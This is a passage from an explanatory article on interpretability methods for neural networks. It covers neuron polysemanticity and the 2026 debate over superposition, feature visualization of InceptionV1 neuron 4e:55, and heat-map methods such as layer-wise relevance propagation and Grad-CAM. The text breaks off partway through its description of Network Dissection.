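# Interpretability tools for neural networks and the interpretation they leave to people

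## Activations, components and the work of saying what they mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the program does its task well, but it doesn't document what they do. Interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of a network respond to what, and how those parts produce the output. Some of their tools return a list of candidate components with a few words beside each. Others return a heat map over a photograph, a diagram of influences, a score between 0 and 1, or a paragraph of English. A person or another program still has to interpret that output, and the interpretation can be wrong even when the tool has computed everything correctly.

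### Neurons, activations and directions

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. Each number in the new list comes from a unit called a neuron. In the simplest kind, a neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total, which in many networks just replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has one activation at each token.

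Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which every token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory. The neurons are in blocks called MLP layers. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So a neuron has an input side (the patterns that activate it) and an output side (the vector it adds), and describing one may reveal little about the other.

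A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as the activations of several neurons at one token. A direction is a fixed weighting of those neurons. The lay guide *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* imagines a network of only three neurons and a researcher who presents it with cats in various contexts, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). That average defines a direction. To measure how strongly it is present in a new activation, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This is the dot product. If the new activation is (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), then:

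0.8 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.40 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.54

A different input with the activation (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08. The second neuron is equally active for both inputs, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the score. A single neuron is a special case of a direction. For example, the direction (1, 0, 0) gives the activation of the first neuron alone.

The arithmetic does not establish that this direction means "cat". If most of the cats in the researcher's examples were pets, 0.54 might measure something closer to "household". A probe, a simple classifier that learns its weighting from labelled examples, also produces a score without establishing what it measures. So does a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Researchers use the term "feature" for a direction or unit that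 a tool proposes as one meaningful component, though it may not have a single meaning.

### Why neurons seemed hard to read

Some neurons stand for one thing, as researchers hoped they all would, but Anthropic's researchers found this rare in large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) illustrates the ideal with an image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the colour red, another only to a left-facing curve and another only to a dog's snout. Many neurons in language models instead looked polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident common theme. The best-known example is a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

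The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons could represent three features if feature A has the direction (1, 0), feature B has (−0.5, 0.87) and feature C has (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. When only B is present, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with B's direction is about 1, and with the other two it is about −0.5. If later neurons compute these dot products and replace negative results with zero, only the neuron for B will be active. When A and B occur together, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product with each of their directions is about 0.5 instead of 1. When all three occur together, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together, which is a reasonable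 assumption for, say, knitting patterns and maritime law. Even then, the first neuron takes a nonzero value for each of the three features, so anyone who studies that neuron alone will find that it responds to a mix of things with no common theme.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Suppose that two neurons carry only two features, with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this and two other ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two involve features that the network does not store as directions, and representations that do not break up into features at all.

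In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped propose the superposition explanation, argued against it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. He argues that superposition was the wrong account of InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures in networks to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect new things that build on what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

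These percentages depend on decisions that people have to make. Cammarata says that they change with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one accepts as "one thing", and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his further worry that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee that nothing is missing, since the same neuron could play another part in combination with others.

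A passage of the essay quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything* calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". An observer who finds no theme in a neuron's activity may have a poor tool or a poor explanation, or the network may have learned badly, generalized in branches, or packed unrelated things together. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), accepts that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept, and it sorts a neuron's activity mainly by its role in the network's computation. It still reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Neurons in recent language models seem more readable than most of the field believed in 2023, but it is unsettled how much more readable they are and how much of the remaining difficulty superposition explains.

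### What makes a component active, and what it does

The most common evidence about a component is its top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large collection of texts or images through the network, records the component's activation at every position, sorts the results and reads the inputs at the top. This takes little effort and often suggests a name for the component within seconds. But it shows only the upper end of the component's activation range, and only for inputs in the collection.

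There is some justification for looking at the strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that divides its neurons among groups called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. The strong activations therefore have most of the influence, at least on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare case where a weak activation matters.

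A more serious limit is that top-activating examples show how a component correlates with the input, but not what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the same token to the output both times, "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Cammarata found a similar problem with a neuron for the Titanic. A labelling tool that used only the text before each activation gave it unrelated labels, but on inspection the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

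A researcher has to change a network's activations to learn how they affect its output. In ablation, the researcher removes a component, for example by setting its activation to zero, and compares the output before and after. In the three-neuron network, setting the first neuron to zero changes (0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0, 0.9, 0.4) and lowers the score on the "cat" direction from 0.54 to 0.14. If the network then writes less about cats, the neuron mattered to that output. In steering, the researcher adds a direction to the activations, or amplifies a feature, and checks whether the output changes. Adding twice the "cat" direction to (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives (1.7, 0.9, 0.7) and raises the score from 0.08 to about 1.6.

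Ablation and steering can both mislead. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed, so an ablation with no visible effect may mean only that other neurons carry the same information. Steering shows what a component does when someone changes its activation, perhaps by much more than any real text would. With both methods, a person can see that the output changed but still has to name the kind of change.

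### Five steps from a number to a claim

Semantic work here means the judgments that connect a component or a number in a network to a stated meaning and its consequences. Sawant and Krejčí describe the usual research cycle as decomposition, description and validation, repeated if validation fails. Dividing the cycle into slightly smaller steps makes the judgments easier to locate. Someone chooses what to look for or which units to examine. Someone collects evidence, names the component, and tests the name against evidence that was not used to choose it. Finally, someone draws a conclusion about the model.

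An invented example shows all five. A researcher is studying how a small language model handles local news. She picks feature 4,217 because it is often active on this kind of text and has no label yet. She runs a year of articles through the model and reads the five sentences with the highest activations.

| Sentence | Highest activation |
|---|---|
| Heavy rain forced the club to cancel Saturday's match. | 9.2 |
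| Because of the snow, the school called off the trip. | 8.8 |
| The gale is too strong, so the ferry will not run today. | 8.5 |
| Organisers scrapped the parade as the storm moved in. | 8.4 |
| With fog on the runway, the airline dropped its morning flight. | 7.9 |

She writes down "bad weather". A colleague reads the same table and writes "cancelled plans". Both labels fit every row, because weather is the usual reason for cancelling anything in this newspaper. To choose between the labels, they try a sentence that fits only one of them, "The singer lost her voice, so the theatre cancelled the show." It doesn't mention weather, so the activation should be near zero if the researcher's label is right and high if her colleague's is. The activation is 8.6, which rules out "bad weather".

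A value near zero would have ruled out "cancelled plans", but "bad weather" and "cancellations caused by the weather" would both still have fit. The actual value of 8.6 does not settle the question either, because "disappointing news" also fits all six sentences. Ruling that out would take a seventh sentence, perhaps about a failed driving test.

Next they ablate the feature. The probability of the word "cancelled" hardly changes, but "refund" becomes much less likely after "Ticket holders can claim a". They can now say that in short news sentences the feature is active when someone cancels something and helps the model predict talk of refunds, but not that the model keeps track of which events will take place. A booking company would want that last claim tested on emails before it relied on the feature to catch cancellations in its customers' messages.

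The first choice, a year of local news, also affected every later step. With a different collection, "bad weather" might have been ruled out at once or never come up. The same issue arises in the dispute about neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to the Goodfire work that how readable a neuron looks depends on the data used to examine it.

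People did every step in the example, but a second model can do most of them. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent, or in some cases a simple similarity search, choose neurons by their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of what they add to the output. Tigges and colleagues used research agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. A separate judge model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage.

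A formal test with a fixed scoring rule can do part of the checking. Given the descriptions, the judge model distinguished with 95% accuracy between random text and passages that activate a neuron. Simulating the neuron's activations token by token from its description was harder. In the high-activation range, the simulated values repaired 73% of the ablation damage that any such substitute could have repaired. The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

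Most labels never get this much testing, and it saves people a lot of reading, but they still need to check the results. The description that left out John and the mistaken verdict on the Titanic neuron both came from automated systems, and in the second case a person had to notice that the tool never looked ahead. Scores need checking too. Random text rarely mentions storms or cancellations, so a judge model given only the label "bad weather" would do very well at telling feature 4,217's top news sentences from random passages. The wrong label would get a high score unless someone had put sentences like the one about the singer into the test set.

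## The vision neuron that responded to cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e), became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. In 2020 a group of researchers described it as responding to both cats and cars. Six years later one of them looked again at the same images for the same network and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes.

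### Making an image for one neuron

A photograph that strongly activates a neuron also contains many things the neuron ignores. Feature visualization avoids this problem by constructing an image from scratch. The standard version for InceptionV1 comes from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). The computer starts with random noise, runs it through the network and reads the neuron's activation. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, then repeats the process, usually hundreds of times. This method, called gradient ascent, changes the image but not the network's weights.

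Suppose a neuron has only two input pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its activation is 3 times the first minus 2 times the second, so the gradient is (3, −2). A grey image, (0.5, 0.5), gives an activation of 0.5. One step of size 0.1 along the gradient changes the image to (0.8, 0.3) and raises the activation to 1.8. After a few more steps the image reaches (1, 0), a white pixel beside a black one, where the activation is highest. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so different starting noise can lead to different final images.

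With real images, plain gradient ascent tends to produce something like television static, which activates the neuron very strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add regularization, constraints that favour images people can read. One common form maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where x is the image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty might be the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, so that speckled images get a larger penalty than smooth ones. Another method shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after small changes.

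Regularization also affects the picture. With the squared-difference penalty and λ = 5, the best image for the two-pixel neuron is (1, 0.8), a white pixel beside a light grey one, instead of white beside black. The neuron hasn't changed, but someone who saw only the regularized image might not guess that it responds to contrast.

A single optimized image can also miss part of what a neuron responds to. The 2017 article dealt with this by producing several images at once and rewarding differences among them. For 4e:55, the results included animal faces and car bodies. This is a sensible way to find a second meaning, but it emphasizes whatever separates the images and may hide a shape that the faces and car bodies share.

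### What the viewer has to add

The finished image has no caption, so a person has to decide which part matters: the colour, the texture, the outline or the object it resembles. *Curve Detectors*, an article about some of the simplest neurons in InceptionV1, warns that reading these images is "a bit of a skill" and tells newcomers to look for the curve shape.

The viewer also has to decide whether a weaker response is a second meaning. The curve detectors respond weakly to edges and angles. The article treats this as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, so it calls the neurons pure. Someone else could have called them neurons for curves, edges and angles. Cammarata, the article's lead author, applies much the same reasoning to far messier neurons in his 2026 argument.

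A good interpretation makes testable predictions. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a map that applies feature visualization to many neurons at once. One map showed how a network tells woks from frying pans. Researchers noticed noodles among the evidence for woks, so they pasted noodles into the corner of images, which fooled the model 45% of the time. Someone had to recognize the noodles in the map, but the test result did not depend on whether anyone else saw them there.

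### The 2020 reading

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks through their neurons and the connections between them, and used neuron 4e:55 to illustrate the main obstacle. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the paper's description of it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Olah and colleagues considered whether the images shared some subtle feature and rejected the idea. They read the visualizations as showing the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

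*Zoom In* also gave an example of how such mixtures might arise. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, apparently by combining windows above with wheels below. Its output spreads over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and thought that it saved the network space. Dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place, so the dog neurons could also represent cars, and later neurons could recover the car signal from their pattern of activity.

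Cammarata now thinks that the group misread this circuit as well. He says that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to store the car. He also says that the group showed no other circuit of this kind, that he has never seen another, and that to his knowledge nobody has published one. This matters more for superposition than the name of 4e:55 does, because a neuron can respond to a mixture for many reasons, but it is hard to say that the network stores the car in a combination that no later neuron reads.

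### Experiments on people who read the images

After *Zoom In*, several groups tested whether these images help people predict what a neuron does. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran one such test on InceptionV1 itself in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. As reference images for a neuron, participants saw either synthetic visualizations or ordinary photographs that activate it strongly. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron more. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single reference image, the figures fell to 65% and 73%. Both experts and lay participants did better with photographs.

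So the synthetic images are informative, but photos found by a simple search through a collection are more informative. The task doesn't test whether people describe the neuron correctly, though. If the choice is between a cat's face and a snail's shell, someone who thinks 4e:55 detects cats and cars will pick the cat, and so will someone who thinks it detects V shapes. Both could get a perfect score over many trials while disagreeing about what the neuron detects.

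A second experiment came closer to testing whether people understand what causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a square in one of two places on a photograph and asked people which covering would change the activation more. People got 60% right without reference images, 68% with synthetic ones, and 66–67% with photographs and other alternatives. All the aids helped a little, and the synthetic images had no substantial advantage.

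Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then asked whether better vision models are easier to read. For *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, they collected more than 120,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped. None of the newer models was easier to read than InceptionV1 (which the paper calls GoogLeNet), and the most recent seemed harder. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with an automated score that correlates well with human results. Across 835 vision models, those with better classification performance tended to have less readable units.

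In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) questioned whether feature visualizations are reliable. They added circuits to a network that made its visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how it handled ordinary photographs. This works because synthetic images look different enough from photographs for a circuit to tell them apart. Such tampering is unlikely in a research model like InceptionV1, but they also found that ordinary, unmodified networks process visualizations very differently from natural images, which is more worrying in practice. They also proved that feature visualization is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. An interpretation of 4e:55 should therefore rest mainly on photographs.

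Researchers meanwhile looked for alternatives to reading neurons directly. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the model's early layers in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. The autoencoders recovered curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set, and split some polysemantic neurons into features that each looked more like one thing. This seems to support the 2020 view that the neurons were mixtures. But a sparse autoencoder might also split a neuron for V shapes into "V-shaped face" and "V-shaped car", making the neuron look like a mixture even though it followed a single rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the more general point that these methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

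### The 2026 reading

Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he describes opening a grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for once, spending a few seconds on what one thing they might have in common. He saw a V shape, since a cat's face narrows towards the chin and the front of a car also narrows when seen at an angle.

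His rule also applied to other things. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times adds that pool tables activate it, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. "Cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to a pool table, so the new label has some predictive success that the old one lacks. The new label fits cat legs, the third item in the 2020 description, less obviously.

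Cammarata often gets unstuck on a neuron by asking how he would describe it without listing groups of nouns. With this approach, he counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage in which he also compares neurons to control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run next. On that view, the important question is what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

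It can also be too easy to find a common theme. Hyperdimensional's account is sympathetic to Cammarata, but its main illustration shows the danger. The illustration is a hypothetical neuron that is active for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and the explanation given is that all of them come from Italy. An imaginative person can find something in common between the items on almost any list, so a theme found this way needs a test that could prove it wrong. For 4e:55, one could show the network a plain V on a blank background, and a cat from an angle at which its face makes no V. If the V is all that matters, the first should activate the neuron strongly and the second should not.

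Cammarata himself seems to have moved away from the strongest version of the claim, that the neuron detects Vs wherever they occur. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision describes the neuron as still detecting cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. The 2020 label could still be useful to someone who wants to know whether the network has detected a cat.

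### Recursive generalization

The V explains one neuron. Cammarata's broader account of why a neuron's related responses can look unrelated is recursive generalization, in which training extends a neuron from one pattern to related ones. Each step makes sense, but the last pattern may have nothing visible in common with the first, as with the neuron that went from "iy" to "do it yourself".

Superposition would group unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, and the particular grouping would be close to arbitrary. Under recursive generalization, the grouping has a history that a researcher can look for by following the neuron through training. Cammarata says the idea first appeared in *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but that he hadn't yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest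 to interpret. He reports that they expanded to respond to related things, in ways that made sense.

An apparent mixture can also disappear when the observer reads the input properly. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on Bengali text and on web addresses encoded in Base64. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words.

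Cammarata's best evidence against superposition in vision models comes from training an improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. Superposition should make smaller networks combine more unrelated things in each neuron, but he says this did not happen. The small versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He also reports that improving the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, took the last layer from almost no interpretable neurons to 99–100% that are easy to interpret. He attributes the original layer's hard-to-interpret neurons to learning problems that such improvements fix.

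These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments by Zimmermann and his colleagues, in which newer vision models were no easier to interpret than the old InceptionV1. The discrepancy may come partly from the different models tested and partly from the people interpreting them. Cammarata has spent thousands of hours with InceptionV1 and knows what kind of pattern he expects to find, while the participants in the experiments matched images without any theory. Running the same kind of experiment on his retrained models would show how easily other people can interpret them.

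Evidence on scale that doesn't depend on human readers is also mixed. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied Rosetta neurons, which are units that recur in separately trained models, in language and vision models from 80 million to 30 billion parameters. Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, and these neurons were more selective. But they made up a smaller fraction of all neurons, so selectivity may increase with scale in this population without increasing across the whole network.

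### What the audits counted

The figures that drew the most attention come from language models, where Cammarata and his colleagues checked how many neurons have one main job.

| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 neurons | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
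| Cammarata, 2026 (preliminary) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job | roughly 90%, plus about 7% with two related jobs and 2–4% not understood |

The table's 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. The first and last rows cover different models and use different units. A neuron with one function at its positive pole and another at its negative pole adds two clean poles to the Qwen3-32B count, but might count as polysemantic in an audit by neuron. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started, also scored descriptions written by GPT-4, so a readable neuron could fail because its description was bad.

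The two GPT-2 XL figures are closer to a fair comparison because the network is the same. With 500 neurons, random sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference between 1.7% and 70%. Better tools or a more generous standard could explain it, but nothing published so far distinguishes between these explanations.

The standard matters most for weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata sees these weak responses as related to a clear central subject. When he considers strong activations in small samples, he gives a higher figure, about 97%, for the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures. But that test is easier to pass than "one meaning", and the "do it yourself" neuron could pass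 it without having one meaning.

This is why Neel Nanda's complaint about the loose definition matters. If a neuron is active for both "iy" and "do it yourself", its training history may explain why, but an observer can't tell from the activation alone which of them is present. Cammarata says that not much in interpretability depends on how one defines "one thing", and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know how networks learn, but someone who wants to monitor a model by watching its neurons needs the stricter definition, or needs to check other neurons to determine which meaning applies. IBTimes UK quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

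In other reactions collected by thezvi, some OpenAI employees called it a possible turning point for science, while Evžen Wybitul remarked that interpretability researchers were mostly saying it was fine.

### Checks from inside and outside Goodfire

The technical companion paper, published on 10 November 2026, supports the general claim much better than the essay does, but it does not replicate the 90% figure. Tigges and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that most neurons have a single role, or one that accounts for nearly all of their effect. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The researchers explicitly do not claim that every neuron means one thing, so their position is weaker than the essay's title suggests.

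The companion paper is also not independent. All five of its contributors, including Cammarata, published it through Goodfire, which sells interpretability products. IBTimes UK puts the company's valuation in February 2026 at $1.25 billion. The company gains if customers believe that networks are readable. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it is no reason to dismiss the results. Head Topics reports that the essay has not been peer reviewed.

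The closest outside work so far comes from Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, who studied what neurons add to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This fits the view that neurons are more readable than they looked in 2023. But they counted single occasions, and a neuron could add unrelated concepts on different occasions without ever adding both at once. Their result is also about the output of language models, so it can't show whether 4e:55, a neuron in a vision model from 2014, represents a V or a mixture of cats and cars.

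## The horse classifier that relied on a source tag, and what heat maps show

Someone can know what neuron 4e:55 detects without knowing whether a particular answer depended on it. A heat map starts from the answer and colours the parts of the photograph that counted towards it. In 2019 researchers used heat maps to find that an image classifier was recognizing some horses by a line of text in the corner of the picture.

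The classifier had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. It used Fisher vectors, an older, non-neural technique that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared it with a neural network trained for the same task. Average precision measures, out of 100, how well a model ranks pictures of horses above other pictures. The Fisher-vector classifier scored 80.45 and the network 81.60, so no one could tell from the scores that they used different evidence.

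The researchers made their heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. For example, if a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Similar rules exist for Fisher-vector models.

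For one photograph of a horse, the network's heat map was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's was brightest on a source tag (a small copyright watermark) in the lower left corner. The researchers found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Apparently nobody had noticed them, although the benchmark had been widely used for years.

The map only suggested that the tag mattered, since something else in that corner, such as the grass, could have produced the same bright patch. The researchers tested this by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier called it a horse. The researchers named this kind of shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but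 was watching his trainer's reactions.

### Sorting the maps before anyone reads them

Reading a heat map for every photograph in a dataset is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which first sorts the maps into groups. The program shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid, links it to the maps most similar to it, and finds groups with many links inside them and few to other maps. A matrix computed from the links has an eigenvalue close to zero for each well-separated group, so counting the eigenvalues before a jump in the sorted list gives an estimate of the number of groups.

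The Fisher-vector classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four groups. The evidence was on a horse and rider in the first group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in the second, and on source tags in the last two, one for upright pictures and the other for wide ones. A person could now look at a few examples from each group instead of every map.

The program only sorted the heat maps, though the paper describes this summary as needing no human interaction. People looked at the examples and supplied the words "source tag" and "hurdle", and they had to recognize that two of the groups were the same shortcut in two picture formats.

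Sorting the heat maps with SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The researchers had missed it when they inspected the network's heat maps by hand for all 20 classes. SpRAy found an unusual group of aeroplane maps with the evidence at the edges of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded each photograph, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

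*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with a segmentation model, which outlines objects in each image. A person can specify what to outline or leave the selection to the model, so the model can do some of the naming that a person would otherwise do.

### Three kinds of picture called a map

An activation map shows one unit's activations across an image. Most image networks apply the same unit at every position of a grid, and the resulting grid of activations is often called a channel. Bright cells show where the unit's pattern occurs, whether or not the network uses that pattern for its answer.

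A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for one output, such as "horse", is. The maps that exposed the source tag were of this type. The simplest saliency map colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter that output's score.

To make an activation atlas, researchers run a very large set of images through the network and collect the activations of many neurons at once. They arrange these lists of numbers on a plane so that similar ones are close together, average the ones in each cell of a grid, and use feature visualization to draw an image for each average. Neighbouring cells have similar activations, but these may come from different parts of unrelated photographs. Because an atlas combines many photographs, the one that showed noodles among the evidence for woks could suggest a shortcut across the whole class, but couldn't show where the evidence was in a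 particular picture of a wok.

### How Grad-CAM makes a saliency map

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used saliency methods, builds its map out of activation maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start by running an image through the network and recording every channel of the last convolutional layer (the last layer that still has a grid of positions). They choose a class and compute the gradient of its score y with respect to each value in each channel. Averaging the gradients over the Z positions of channel k gives the channel's weight:

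αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the activation of channel k in row i and column j. The heat map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values replaced by zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a tiny network has two channels, each a 2 × 2 grid. Channel 1 is active at the top of the picture, where there is a rider, and channel 2 at the bottom, where there is a source tag. For the class "horse", the gradients in channel 1 are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average 0.1. Those in channel 2 are 1.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, which average 1. For the class "person", suppose the weights are 0.5 for channel 1 and −1 for channel 2.

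| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map for "horse" | Map for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The activations are the same for both classes, but the "horse" map is brightest on the tag and the "person" map is brightest on the rider. At the bottom left, where the tag is, the sum for "person" is −3, which becomes zero in the map, so a viewer can't tell from it that the tag counted against "person".

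Averaging the gradients can also put the bright patch in the wrong place. If the gradients in channel 2 had been 0, 0, 0 and 4, their average would still be 1 and the "horse" map would be identical. It would be brightest at the bottom left, even though a small change there would have no effect on the score. This can't happen in networks that average each channel before computing the score, because their gradients are the same at every position. Real maps are also coarse. The map for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, is a 14 × 14 grid that the software enlarges to cover the photograph.

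### From a place to a property

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers concluded that the network had learned a gender stereotype. They counted the people in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added images of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, and accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

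A bright patch on someone's head would look the same whether the network was using gender, age or a surgical cap. The researchers inferred that it was using gender from the kind of mistakes it made, and the counts and the retrained model supported this inference. They also had to decide that gender was an improper basis for the answer. If the maps had been bright on stethoscopes, the researchers might not have changed the training set, although plenty of nurses carry stethoscopes too.

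*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between "where" and "what". In its example, a classifier uses an animal's ears. A heat map can show that the ears matter, but not whether the network responds to their pointed shape, round shape or narrow base.

### When people label the regions first

People describe what a saliency map shows after the tool has run. In *Network Dissection* (2017), people outline and name image regions beforehand, and a fixed rule then names each unit. The labelled collection, Broden, includes colours, textures, objects and scenes.

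The program records a unit's activation maps for all the images and keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations, which turns each map into a region. It then measures how well these regions match the labelled regions for each concept:

overlap score = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one of them)

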